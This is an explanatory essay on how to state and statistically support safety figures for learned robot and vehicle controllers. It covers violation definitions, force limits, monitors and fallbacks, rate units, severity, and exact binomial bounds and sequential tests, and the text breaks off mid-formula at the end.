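# Evidence standards for safety claims about learned control policies

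## What does a safety figure for a learned controller claim?

A learned control policy is a program, trained on data instead of written by hand, that chooses the actions of a robot, vehicle or other machine based on observations such as camera images and joint positions. Developers usually report its safety as a number, such as "violations in 1% of episodes". A customer, a regulator or the developer's own management uses that number to decide whether the machine may run near people, so they need to know what it measures, over which cases, and for which version of the system.

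*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example of a learned controller for robot arms. The policy takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state, and produces a short sequence of movement commands. On one set of simulated tasks, it produces 16 steps at a time. The robot carries out the first eight, and then the policy runs again on new images. A network with 552 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, turns the images and the instruction into lists of numbers. A smaller network, which the researchers trained on recorded demonstrations of each task, turns those lists into movements.

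A learned controller for a vehicle can be limited to braking. One of the test systems in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) is a braking controller that maps raw camera images directly to a control action in CARLA, a driving simulator.

### Why testing carries so much of the weight

An engineer can read a hand-written controller's code to find the rule for when it brakes, such as below a certain gap at a certain speed. A learned controller's code contains no such rule. It describes a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and the controller's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists this among the differences between learned systems and conventional software. Engineers normally break a requirement down into smaller ones until each matches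 a piece of code, but this method may not fully describe what a learned system does. The agency adds that nobody can separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

A proof, where one is available, is stronger evidence than any test. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set, and it works on small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how an early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. But the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the ACAS Xu networks are tiny, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP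 2026)*. The largest network in that year's contest had 138 million parameters. It classifies images, and the properties to be proved were about whether small changes to the pixels could change the label, which is very different from proving that a robot never hits anyone. The large network inside ScaleVLA has 4,000 times as many parameters as that image classifier, although it uses only a fraction of them at each step. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

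Learned controllers are hard to verify because of feedback as well as size. Each action changes the world, which changes the next observation, and this repeats for hundreds of steps. A safety proof has to track a whole set of possible states through the controller and the physics at each step, and the computed set gets looser as the network gets bigger. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of this approach at a few hundred neurons. Verification is harder still when the controller uses cameras, because it also requires a model of how each state of the world turns into an image. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), finds that many tools handle only fairly shallow networks of a simple layered kind, while the best robot policies increasingly use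 more complicated designs that current tools often cannot analyse.

Proof is still possible for parts of a system. The 2025 work on motion planners leaves the large planner unproved but puts a tracking controller underneath it that is small enough to verify. For the large learned part itself, the main option left is to run it many times and count failures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) supports this approach by showing that a statistical test can check, at a stated level of confidence, whether a network stays under a chosen risk threshold. The test needs no access to the network's internals and still works on very large models.

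Statistical verification supports a weaker claim than exhaustive verification, which covers all behaviours of a system. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), statistical verification covers a fraction 1 − δ of those behaviours, where δ is a small failure probability that the engineer picks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* objects, citing EASA's guidance, that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. This is correct, so a test result can only support a claim about a rate among cases like the tested ones, not a guarantee about each case. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that conclusions from simulated testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real operation.

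### Runs, violations and refusals

An *episode* is one complete run of the policy from a start state to an end, such as one delivery or one attempt to plug in a charger. A *violation* is an event defined in advance as unsafe, such as a collision or a force above a limit. The *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by a stated number of units, such as episodes, hours or miles. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines violations explicitly for its example of a small car on a race track. The car violates its limits if it leaves the track, if its speed falls outside 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second, or if it turns faster than a set rate.

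Many systems add a *monitor*, a component that estimates whether a case is safe for the policy to carry out. If the monitor clears the case, its output is a *safety claim*. If it does not, the system *abstains* and control passes to a *fallback*, which may be another controller, a fixed procedure such as braking, or a person. Some monitors, like those that Wang and colleagues describe, check the policy's proposed action repeatedly while the machine moves.

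*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-arm system of the same name that decides whether to carry out each proposed action or abstain. The policy generates several candidate actions, a small network scores the chosen one for the risk of excessive force, and the robot moves only if the score is below a threshold. In simulation, 8.6% of decisions ended in a violation when the robot could not abstain. When it could, it acted on 80% of decisions, and 3.1% of those ended in a violation.

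Singh and colleagues call that 80% "coverage". Statisticians use the same word for how often a prediction set contains the true value, so *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) has to specify which meaning it uses. *Claim coverage* is a less ambiguous name for the share of all cases in which the system makes a safety claim.

Neither the monitor nor the fallback is safe by definition. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) counted a robot run as unsafe if the robot left a permitted box of space. That happened in 42.88% of runs with the policy alone and in 22.69% when the robot was stopped at the monitor's alarm. Some unsafe runs came without warning. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) falls back on braking when none of its candidate paths passes the safety check. The braking does not have to pass that check, although hard braking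 in traffic can also cause a collision. The other common fallback is to hand over to a person. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) recommends that the robot halt and request help when its learned safety filter has become unreliable.

### Four jobs for data

Developers use *training data* to fit the parameters of the policy, and of the monitor if they train that too. They use a *tuning set* to choose settings, provisional thresholds, which version of the model to keep, and how to divide cases into groups. After fixing those choices, they use a *calibration set* to determine the final threshold or bound. Finally, with nothing left to choose, they use the *test set* once to produce the figure they report.

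Real projects often merge or skip a role. Singh and colleagues divided 1,250 decisions into 500 for training the risk predictor, 375 for calibrating its threshold and 375 for testing. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which studies language models that may decline to answer a question, trains its scores and picks its thresholds on one tuning split. It then freezes both and uses a second split to certify the error rates and a third to test how often the model still answers.

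### What a complete figure asserts

"Violations in 1% of episodes" is an incomplete claim. A complete one, for a hypothetical delivery robot, might read: *when run without a monitor on simulated deliveries drawn at random from one campus's order log, version 4 of the driving policy collides with a person or an object in at most 7% of episodes, at 95% confidence.* This specifies an event (a collision), a population of cases (deliveries from that log, in that simulator), a rate with its unit (per episode), a degree of confidence, and the exact object tested (version 4, no monitor). If any of these is missing, a reader can easily misinterpret the number.

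The population of test cases matters more than people tend to expect. On two groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, Yu and colleagues measured success rates of 96.8% and 98.6%. When they altered the objects or the surroundings and ran the same policies without retraining, the average success rate fell to 45.1%. These figures measure success rather than safety, but a violation rate depends on the choice of cases in the same way.

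A safety figure needs a degree of confidence because a finite number of runs can give a misleading result by chance. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a gap between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be just sampling noise. A confidence bound uses the number of trials to set a margin around the observed rate.

The exact system a safety figure describes is probably the easiest part of the claim to get wrong, since a modern system has so many pieces. When Yu and colleagues replaced a 2-billion-parameter network with a 552-billion-parameter one, keeping the demonstrations and the design of the action network the same, a real robot's success at plugging in a charger rose from 4 times out of 10 to 9. A safety figure for the first system would not have applied to the second. A subtler mistake is to certify one thing and deploy another. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives a statistical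 guarantee about the make-up of a training set, but states that this does not bound the behaviour of the trained policy. Two training runs on the same certified data can differ in their random starting point alone, and a bad one "can only be caught by running it".

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, observed that papers on robot learning commonly gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. One simple improvement, which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) lists as good practice, is to report counts instead of percentages. "6 of 600" and "1 of 100" are both 1%, but the larger sample gives a much more precise estimate of the true rate.

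### One thousand simulated deliveries

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot simulate 1,000 episodes, each a single delivery, and count an episode as a violation if the robot collides with a person or an object. The counts that follow are invented. Before each episode, the monitor takes the start state and the route as input and either clears the delivery for the learned policy or declines it.

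The system clears 600 of 1,000 deliveries, so claim coverage is 60%, and 6 of those 600 end in a violation. It abstains on the other 400, and the fallback drives the robot slowly to the edge of the path and stops it there. Of those 400 deliveries, 2 end in a violation.

In a simulator, the developers can also reset the 400 declined deliveries to their start states and run the policy on them anyway, purely for evaluation. The policy commits a violation in 44 of them. Together with the 6 from the cleared group, that makes 50 deliveries out of 1,000 that the policy cannot complete safely. On real pavements, the developers could find the figure of 44 only by letting the robot attempt the deliveries that the monitor had declined.

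From these counts the developers can compute five figures, all of them correct.

| Figure | Count | Question that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 50 of 1,000 | How often would the policy violate if it ran every delivery with no monitor? |
| 1.0% | 6 of 600 | When the monitor clears a delivery, how often does a violation follow? (the *false-claim rate*) |
| 0.6% | 6 of 1,000 | In what share of all deliveries does the monitor give clearance and a violation follow? |
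| 0.8% | 8 of 1,000 | How often does the whole system, fallback included, end in a violation? |
| 12% | 6 of 50 | Of the deliveries that are unsafe for the policy, what share does the monitor clear? (the *miss rate*) |

The first four figures could all appear in a brochure as the "violation rate", but the largest is more than eight times the smallest.

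## What counts as a violation, and per what?

All five figures for the delivery robot depend on the choice to count every collision, and only collisions, as violations. If the developers had ignored collisions below walking speed, or also counted every pass within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian, the same 1,000 simulated deliveries would have produced different figures.

### Where to put the limit

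For robot arms, a violation is often a contact force above some limit. The violation rate that Singh and colleagues measured for a simulated arm without abstention depended heavily on the limit they chose. With a single limit of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-litre bottle of water, the rate was 45%. It fell to 8.6% when they gave each of the ten tasks its own limit, based on how hard experts press during that task.

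To find the limit for a task, they replayed 50 expert demonstrations in the simulator and recorded the highest force in each. They took the 99th percentile of those 50 peaks (p99) and added a margin of 10 newtons, but never went below 50:

limit = max(50 N, p99 + 10 N)

The 99th-percentile force was 28 newtons for cream cheese, so the limit stayed at 50 newtons. It was 89 for ketchup, which gave a limit of 99, and 250 for butter, which gave a limit of 260.

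The argument for this rule is that the uniform limit counts normal handling as a violation. The experts exceeded 50 newtons in 92% of butter demonstrations and 22% of tomato-sauce demonstrations. If nearly every competent attempt at a task counts as a violation, the violation rate mostly reflects the task rather than the policy.

Taking a limit from experts assumes that whatever experts do is harmless. The procedure doesn't check whether the butter, the gripper or the table can withstand 260 newtons. Because butter's limit is so generous, its violation rate is 1.7%, compared with 15% for ketchup, even though the forces on butter are far higher. One or two rough demonstrations can also set the limit, since the 99th percentile of 50 values lies between the two highest. Singh and colleagues also list a butter limit of 323 newtons for a second policy, which they say grips heavy objects with more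 sustained force. A rougher policy shouldn't get a looser limit, because a limit on harm should depend on what the object and its surroundings can withstand.

The paper's exact rates also need some caution, because its table and text differ. The per-task rates in the table average 4.9% with tasks weighted equally, and the highest is 16%, whereas the text gives 8.6% overall and a range up to 24%. The drop from 45% is good evidence that the limit matters a lot, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect.

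The alternative is to take limits from outside the data. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeVLA-Bench* for two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and a set of kitchen tasks called RoboCasa-365. Before evaluating any policy, they set limits based on safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks. A run is unsafe if, for example, a contact force reaches 200 newtons, a bystander object moves 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts 15 degrees. A limit doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, so the tilt limit is off when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

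They then rescored the same recorded runs with different force limits, changing nothing else. The table gives the average share of runs that broke at least one limit of any kind.

| Force limit | Unsafe runs, LIBERO | Unsafe runs, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| 200 N | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |

On LIBERO, the choice of force limit changes the safety rate by 26 percentage points, while the 18 policies differ by only about 10 points at the 200-newton limit. The policies' ranking is more stable than their rates, but at 500 newtons the policy with the best safety rate was no longer the sole leader in all five task groups.

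Using an outside standard doesn't settle what counts as a violation either. Fan and colleagues took their limit of 200 newtons from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, cite the same document for a limit of 140 newtons. The specification sets force limits for regions of the human body, and neither simulation contains any people, so both numbers are proxies. Fan and colleagues say that their limits are not certification thresholds. On one of their kitchen tasks, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the limit or the task.

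Expert data can still be used to test a limit, even if it isn't used to set it. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran its violation detector on human demonstrations as well as on learned policies. On kitchen tasks, the detector flagged 0.73% of the requirements it checked in the human runs and 6.6% in the policies' runs. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations flagged in the human runs across two benchmarks. This check is much better at finding false alarms than missed harm, because the reviewer looked at only 19 cases that the detector had passed. Even so, it would have immediately ruled out a limit that 92% of butter demonstrations break.

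### Peaks, presses and harm without force

A force limit also needs to include how long the force may exceed it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit monitored a simulated task in which the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. One policy succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, but in 42 of those 49 the force exceeded 140 newtons, each time while a finger was pressing the stove button. Most of these rises were brief. They then wrote a second rule that required the force to stay below 280 newtons and to drop back below 140 within half a second of exceeding it. Only 15 of the 49 successful runs broke this rule.

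The second rule is probably closer to what a safety engineer would want, but it was written after the policies' results under the first rule were known. That is fine for exploring what a rule measures, though a developer who revises the event definition this way needs new runs for the reported figure.

In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey of robots that work through sustained contact, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) say that a practical definition should limit the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time). It should also set separate limits for particular regions or phases of a task, such as fragile surfaces and no-touch zones. They add that progress on the safety of general-purpose robot policies depends partly on standardised metrics for force and violations.

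Some harms involve no unusual force. Huang and colleagues count a violation when the robot touches raw food and then grasps ready-to-eat food without cleaning in between. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of safety, whether the plan is harmless, from limits on physical contact. A robot can carry out a harmful plan gently or use too much force on a harmless one, so a developer needs to say which kind of violation the figure covers.

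### Per step, per episode or per opportunity

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each time step, and an episode lasts 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a violation is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so about 39% of episodes contain at least one violation. Both rates are correct, but a reader who sees only the per-step rate could badly underestimate how often episodes contain a violation.

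Steps in a real run are rarely independent, because a robot that is pressing too hard now will often still be pressing too hard a moment later. Without independence, we can infer only from a rate of 0.1% per step that an episode has 0.5 violating steps on average. If every bad episode has exactly one bad step, half of all episodes are bad, but if bad episodes are bad from start to finish, only 0.1% of them are. The per-step rate is the same in both cases, so the developer has to count bad episodes directly.

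Per-step rates also give long violations more weight than short ones, regardless of how much harm they cause. In the LIBERO runs that Fan and colleagues scored, excessive force typically lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds, while a bystander object that the robot pushed out of place typically stayed there for 42 steps. The displaced object would therefore add about forty times as much to a per-step rate as the excessive force.

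Counting per episode has a different weakness, since longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore also count violations per *triggered event*, meaning a situation in which a safety requirement applies. Grasping an object, for instance, triggers the requirement to hold it stably until release. On kitchen tasks, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest, while violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 to about 0.075. So the policies handled each situation less reliably in long tasks, but much of the fivefold increase in the share of episodes with a violation came from meeting more situations.

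The choice between the two units can also affect whether a policy appears to have improved. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, with success rates from 17.8% to 54.7%. The most capable version had 26% fewer violations than the least capable, but it also had 26% fewer triggered events, and the rate of violations per triggered event stayed at around 0.05 for all three. This means the most capable version got into fewer risky situations but was no safer once in them.

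A customer mostly cares about harm per delivery, while an engineer looking for the cause cares about harm per opportunity. The second rate can mislead because the policy's own behaviour affects the number of opportunities. Huang and colleagues found that failed runs trigger more events than successful ones, through retries and incidental contacts, so a clumsy policy can lower its harm per opportunity by increasing the denominator. Publishing the raw counts lets readers compute either rate.

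Suppose the delivery robot's 1,000 simulated deliveries cover 800 kilometres, and each of the policy's 50 violating deliveries involves one collision. That is a collision in 5% of deliveries, or one every 16 kilometres. On a second campus with routes twice as long, more than 5% of deliveries would probably involve a collision, even if the robot drove just as well.

### How bad was it?

Counting violations gives each one the same weight, regardless of severity. Suppose the policy has 50 collisions, of which 49 scrape a kerb or a bin and one knocks down a pedestrian, while a newer version has 60 collisions, all scrapes. The older version would rank as safer by count alone, even though it hit a pedestrian.

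Fan and colleagues add a severity score for this reason. For contact forces, the score is 0 up to the limit of 200 newtons, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at 400:

severity = min(1, (force − 200) / 200)

A contact of 201 newtons has a severity score of 0.005, and one of 300 newtons has a score of 0.5. Other limits have similar scales. Each run gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it had none, and the severity index is the average over all runs. On the kitchen tasks, the policy π0 had the fewest successful runs with a violation (12.3% of all runs), but its severity index of 0.318 was the worst of the nine policies.

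The index stops at 1, so 500 newtons scores the same as 400. Tilting a cup by 30 degrees also scores 1, so a probable spill counts as much as a heavy blow. Fan and colleagues warn that equal scores don't represent equal harm. Because the index is an average, one disaster in a thousand runs barely changes it, so it makes sense to also report the worst event in its own units, such as the highest force in newtons or the number of people hit. For simulated robots, even the highest force is approximate, because the simulator computes contact forces once per step and smooths out brief peaks.

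### Average cost against frequency

Constrained reinforcement learning has a different way of combining frequency and severity. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The constrained version also assigns a cost to unsafe steps, for example 1 for each step in contact with a hazard, and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget *d*:

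E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, helped establish this way of measuring safety. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a newer benchmark for robot policies that follow written instructions, says that safe-reinforcement-learning benchmarks emphasise constraint satisfaction and accumulated cost. It also reports accumulated cost, along with the time spent at risk and a breakdown of runs by success and safety.

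The budget applies to an average, which can hide large overruns in individual episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 and two hypothetical policies both average 20. Policy A uses exactly 20 in every episode, while policy B uses 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%. Both pass, even though B uses eight times the budget in 10% of episodes and A never exceeds it.

The share of episodes that go over budget can be much higher than 10%. A policy that costs 26 in three-quarters of its episodes and 0 in the rest averages 19.5, so it passes despite going over budget most of the time. For costs that are never negative, an average of 20 guarantees only that no more than 80% of episodes reach 25 (20 divided by 25, by Markov's inequality).

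Which of the two is safer depends on the definition, though. Wang and colleagues use the one common in control theory, under which a system is safe only if it never enters a forbidden state. If each unit of cost is one step in contact with a hazard, A touches a hazard in every episode, so its violation rate under this definition is 100%, while B's is 10%.

The right figure depends on the harm. An average is reasonable when small harms add up and the same owner bears them all, as with scuffed paint or worn joints. It is a poor measure when one bad episode can injure someone. A developer who reports average cost should also report the share of episodes with any cost, the share over budget, and the average over the worst tenth of episodes. That last figure is 20 for A and 200 for B here.

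### Safety without success, and success without safety

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot has no collisions, so safety figures need a completion figure beside them. Success figures also need a safety figure, because benchmarks that record only success miss a great deal of harm. Fifteen of the policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO had success rates above 90%, and 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. The policy with the best safety rate succeeded in 97.6% of runs but succeeded safely in only 80.6%. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a limit.

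Separate success and safety rates don't show how the two outcomes overlap. The next table gives all four combinations, calculated from the results for two policies on the kitchen tasks.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

The two policies have almost the same overall safety rate, 52.0% and 50.1%. But more than half of the first policy's safe runs failed the task, while nearly all of the second's completed it. The second policy also has almost twice as many unsafe successes, which a success-only benchmark would count as successes.

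An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how a safety rate can improve for a bad reason. Without safety instructions in its prompt, a robot policy succeeded in 43.9% of runs and committed a violation in 71.8%. When they added a long list of safety rules, violations fell to 65.1% of runs and success fell to 6.9%. Judged on violations alone, the long prompt is an improvement, even though the robot almost never finishes a task. They tried this on only one policy and call the experiment exploratory.

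A policy's success rate does not reliably indicate how safe it is. On LIBERO, Huang and colleagues found that policies with higher success had fewer violations per triggered event. On the harder kitchen tasks, they found no clear relationship among five policies, and the most successful ones tended to have more violations. Safety can improve with little loss of success. Fan and colleagues retrained one policy on pairs of successful runs that began from the same starting point, one safe and one unsafe. On a set of LIBERO tasks, its safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

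Success needs as careful a definition as violation does. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took 47 runs that a benchmark had scored as successes at placing two mugs on plates, and let the policy run for one more second. The mugs stayed correctly placed throughout that second in only 16 runs. In one run, a mug touched the plate while the robot was still holding it, and the robot then lifted it off again.

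## How many trials does a low violation rate need?

The delivery robot's monitor cleared 600 simulated deliveries, and 6 of them ended in a collision. The observed collision rate is 1%, but another 600 deliveries from the same order log could easily have produced 3 collisions, or 10. The developers need an upper bound on the true rate, which depends on how many independent deliveries they simulated.

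### From a count to a bound

Let p be the true violation rate, n the number of independent episodes, and X the number of those episodes that end in a violation. The chance of seeing k violations or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes contain the violation. This chance falls steadily as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it equals 5%, because any higher rate would make a count as low as k less than 5% likely.

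Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives this bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it involves no approximation. Whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of tests. Spreadsheets and statistics packages compute it as the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Software can be checked against Scholz's example, in which 12 events in 1,600 trials should give 1.21%.

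With no violations, the sum has a single term, and the bound solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is known as the *rule of three*.

| Violations | Episodes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.10% |
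| 1 | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 600 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 6.3% |

The last row shows the robot's policy running every delivery without a monitor. Its upper bound is slightly below 7%, which supports a claim of "at most 7%". The monitor's miss rate is much less certain because it is estimated from only 50 unsafe deliveries. The monitor cleared 6 of them, so the observed rate is 12%, with an upper bound of 22%.

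Robot tests usually have too few trials to establish a low violation rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol with 50 real runs or 200 simulated ones for each policy, task and condition. With no violations, these would give upper bounds on the violation rate of 5.8% and 1.5%. That many runs is enough to compare success rates, where an error of a few points may not matter much, but not to support a claim of one violation in a thousand runs.

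A bound involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The violation rate is the share of future deliveries with a violation, and the confidence level is how often the method gives a valid bound. With 0 violations in 300 episodes, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.5%, even though the robot hasn't changed.

A strict test also rejects many good policies. A test that allows no violations needs 299 episodes to show a rate below 1%, and a policy with a true rate of 0.5% would pass it only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few violations gives such a policy a better chance of passing.

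### The interval of no width

Many introductory courses teach a simpler bound, based on the normal distribution. For an observed rate r, the one-sided 95% version is

r + 1.645 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

When there are no violations, r and the square root are both 0, so the upper bound is 0%. This would imply that a hundred deliveries without a collision prove the robot can never collide. If its true rate were 1%, it would complete 100 deliveries without a collision 37% of the time, so this supposed 95% bound would be wrong in at least 37% of tests. The bound is still too low with one violation in 100 (2.6% instead of 4.7%), and slightly too low with 6 in 600 (1.7% instead of 2.0%).

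*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the normal approximation for this reason and uses the exact bound to test policies whose internals the buyer can't inspect. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) also recommends binomial bounds for certifying safety, rather than a form of conformal prediction that several earlier papers had misapplied.

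Another estimate after zero violations in n episodes is 1/(n + 1), which assumes that the next episode would have failed. Scholz calculates that this is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

### What counts as one trial

The exact bound requires that episodes be independent and have the same chance of a violation. Developers can arrange this in a simulator. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and randomly draw a new start state and new sensor and actuator noise.

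Steps within an episode are not independent, since one bad contact can last many steps. Jobs done in sequence can also depend on each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, the robot does a series of jobs without a reset between them, so a single dropped part could spoil several later jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* concludes that an analysis should treat the whole run as the statistical unit or model the dependence between jobs.

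Repeating one scene is more subtle because the repeats can come out differently. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran a policy repeatedly in identical simulated kitchen scenes, and the average success rate still moved by 2 to 3 percentage points. The policy uses random noise to generate its actions, so the repeats measure the effect of that noise but provide no evidence about kitchens that were not tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise counts objects rather than runs for a claim about unseen objects.

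Episode outcomes can also share a cause that nobody recorded. *Mulligan* (2026) reports that a policy dropped from 13 successes in 20 runs to 0 in 8, from identical starting conditions, after an unrelated change to the lab. If the policy's success rate had stayed at 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. All the runs in one session share the lighting, the camera mounts and usually the operator, so even a thousand runs in one afternoon sample only one set of those conditions.

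The *design effect* estimates how much such clustering costs. If episodes come in groups of m, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of trials = n / design effect

Suppose the robot's 600 cleared deliveries were 60 routes driven 10 times each, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 600 deliveries provide about as much information as 316 independent ones. Scaling the 6 violations down by the same factor and putting both numbers into the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 2.5% instead of 2.0%. With ρ = 0.5, the upper bound is about 4.4%.

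These adjusted bounds are rough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the same correction to tests of language models, warns that the design effect is an approximation for variances, so using it in a binomial formula is only a heuristic. A model that lets the violation rate vary between groups is better justified. Both methods need a value for ρ, and six violations are far too few to estimate it well.

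More repeats can't fix a shortage of scenes. For a single group with correlation ρ, the effective number of trials never exceeds 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of observations needed to match n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, 9 repeats of a route provide as much information as 5 independent deliveries, 81 repeats provide as much as 9, and no number of repeats provides as much as 10. If simulated routes are easy to generate, the developers should draw a new one for each episode.

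### One trained policy, or a way of training

All 600 deliveries used version 4 of the robot's driving policy, so the 2.0% bound applies to version 4 with its monitor, not to a version retrained on the same data. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so retraining with a different seed gives a different policy.

Policies trained with different seeds can perform very differently. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports four policies trained from the same demonstrations with different seeds. In ten attempts each on a real arm, they started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. Their errors on held-out recordings differed by only about 1%, so the usual check during training would have missed the problem. Across all the paper's tests of this type of policy, chance alone would produce differences this large between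 seeds about 4% of the time. For a second type of policy, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would explain.

Larger simulated tests have found smaller differences between seeds. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two designs with five seeds each, and average success rates ranged from 77.2% to 80.0% for one and from 75.5% to 79.0% for the other. Small tests make it hard to separate differences between seeds from sampling noise. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), the success rates for picking and placing a cylinder were 82.5%, 85% and 92.5% across three seeds, but with 40 runs per seed, this spread could easily be sampling noise. None of these experiments measured violations, and the rate of a rare violation may vary between seeds more or less than the success rate does.

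A customer who buys a frozen version 4 needs trials of version 4. A developer who says that a training method produces safe policies, or who plans to retrain every month and skip the testing, is making a claim about training runs, so each seed counts as one independent trial. If five training runs all produce a policy that meets the safety target, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that would miss it. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. For large policies, this is far more expensive than testing each new version before release.

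### Stopping when the results look good

The exact bound also assumes that the developers chose the number of episodes in advance. Suppose they want to show a violation rate below 1%, plan 299 episodes, and see a collision at episode 120. They might keep going until the bound drops below 1%, which takes 473 episodes in total with one violation, 628 with two, and 773 with three. Each of these four tests is valid if it is the only one planned, but a developer who tries them in turn and stops at the first pass gets four chances to pass.

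| Check at episode | Violations allowed | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 1% has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

After four checks, the chance of a false pass is more than twice the stated 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, the policy would be certain to pass eventually. Testing several policies and reporting only the best one similarly raises the chance of a false pass.

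A *sequential test* lets the developers check the results after every episode. One such test keeps a running score of the evidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The score starts at 1. The developers guess in advance what a good policy's rate would be, say 0.2%. They then multiply the score by 0.998/0.99 after each clean episode and by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth, after each violation. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developers can stop as soon as the score reaches 20. A poor guess makes the test longer but not invalid.

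This freedom requires more episodes. The score takes 373 clean episodes to reach 20, compared with 299 in the fixed test, and each violation adds about 200 more.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a similar construction to decide whether a new robot policy is better than an old one. Comparisons can be expensive: according to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy in a conventional test. In their method, called N-SCORE, each round runs both policies and scores each from 0 to 1. If the old policy scores r₀ and the new one r₁, the evidence is multiplied by

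1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

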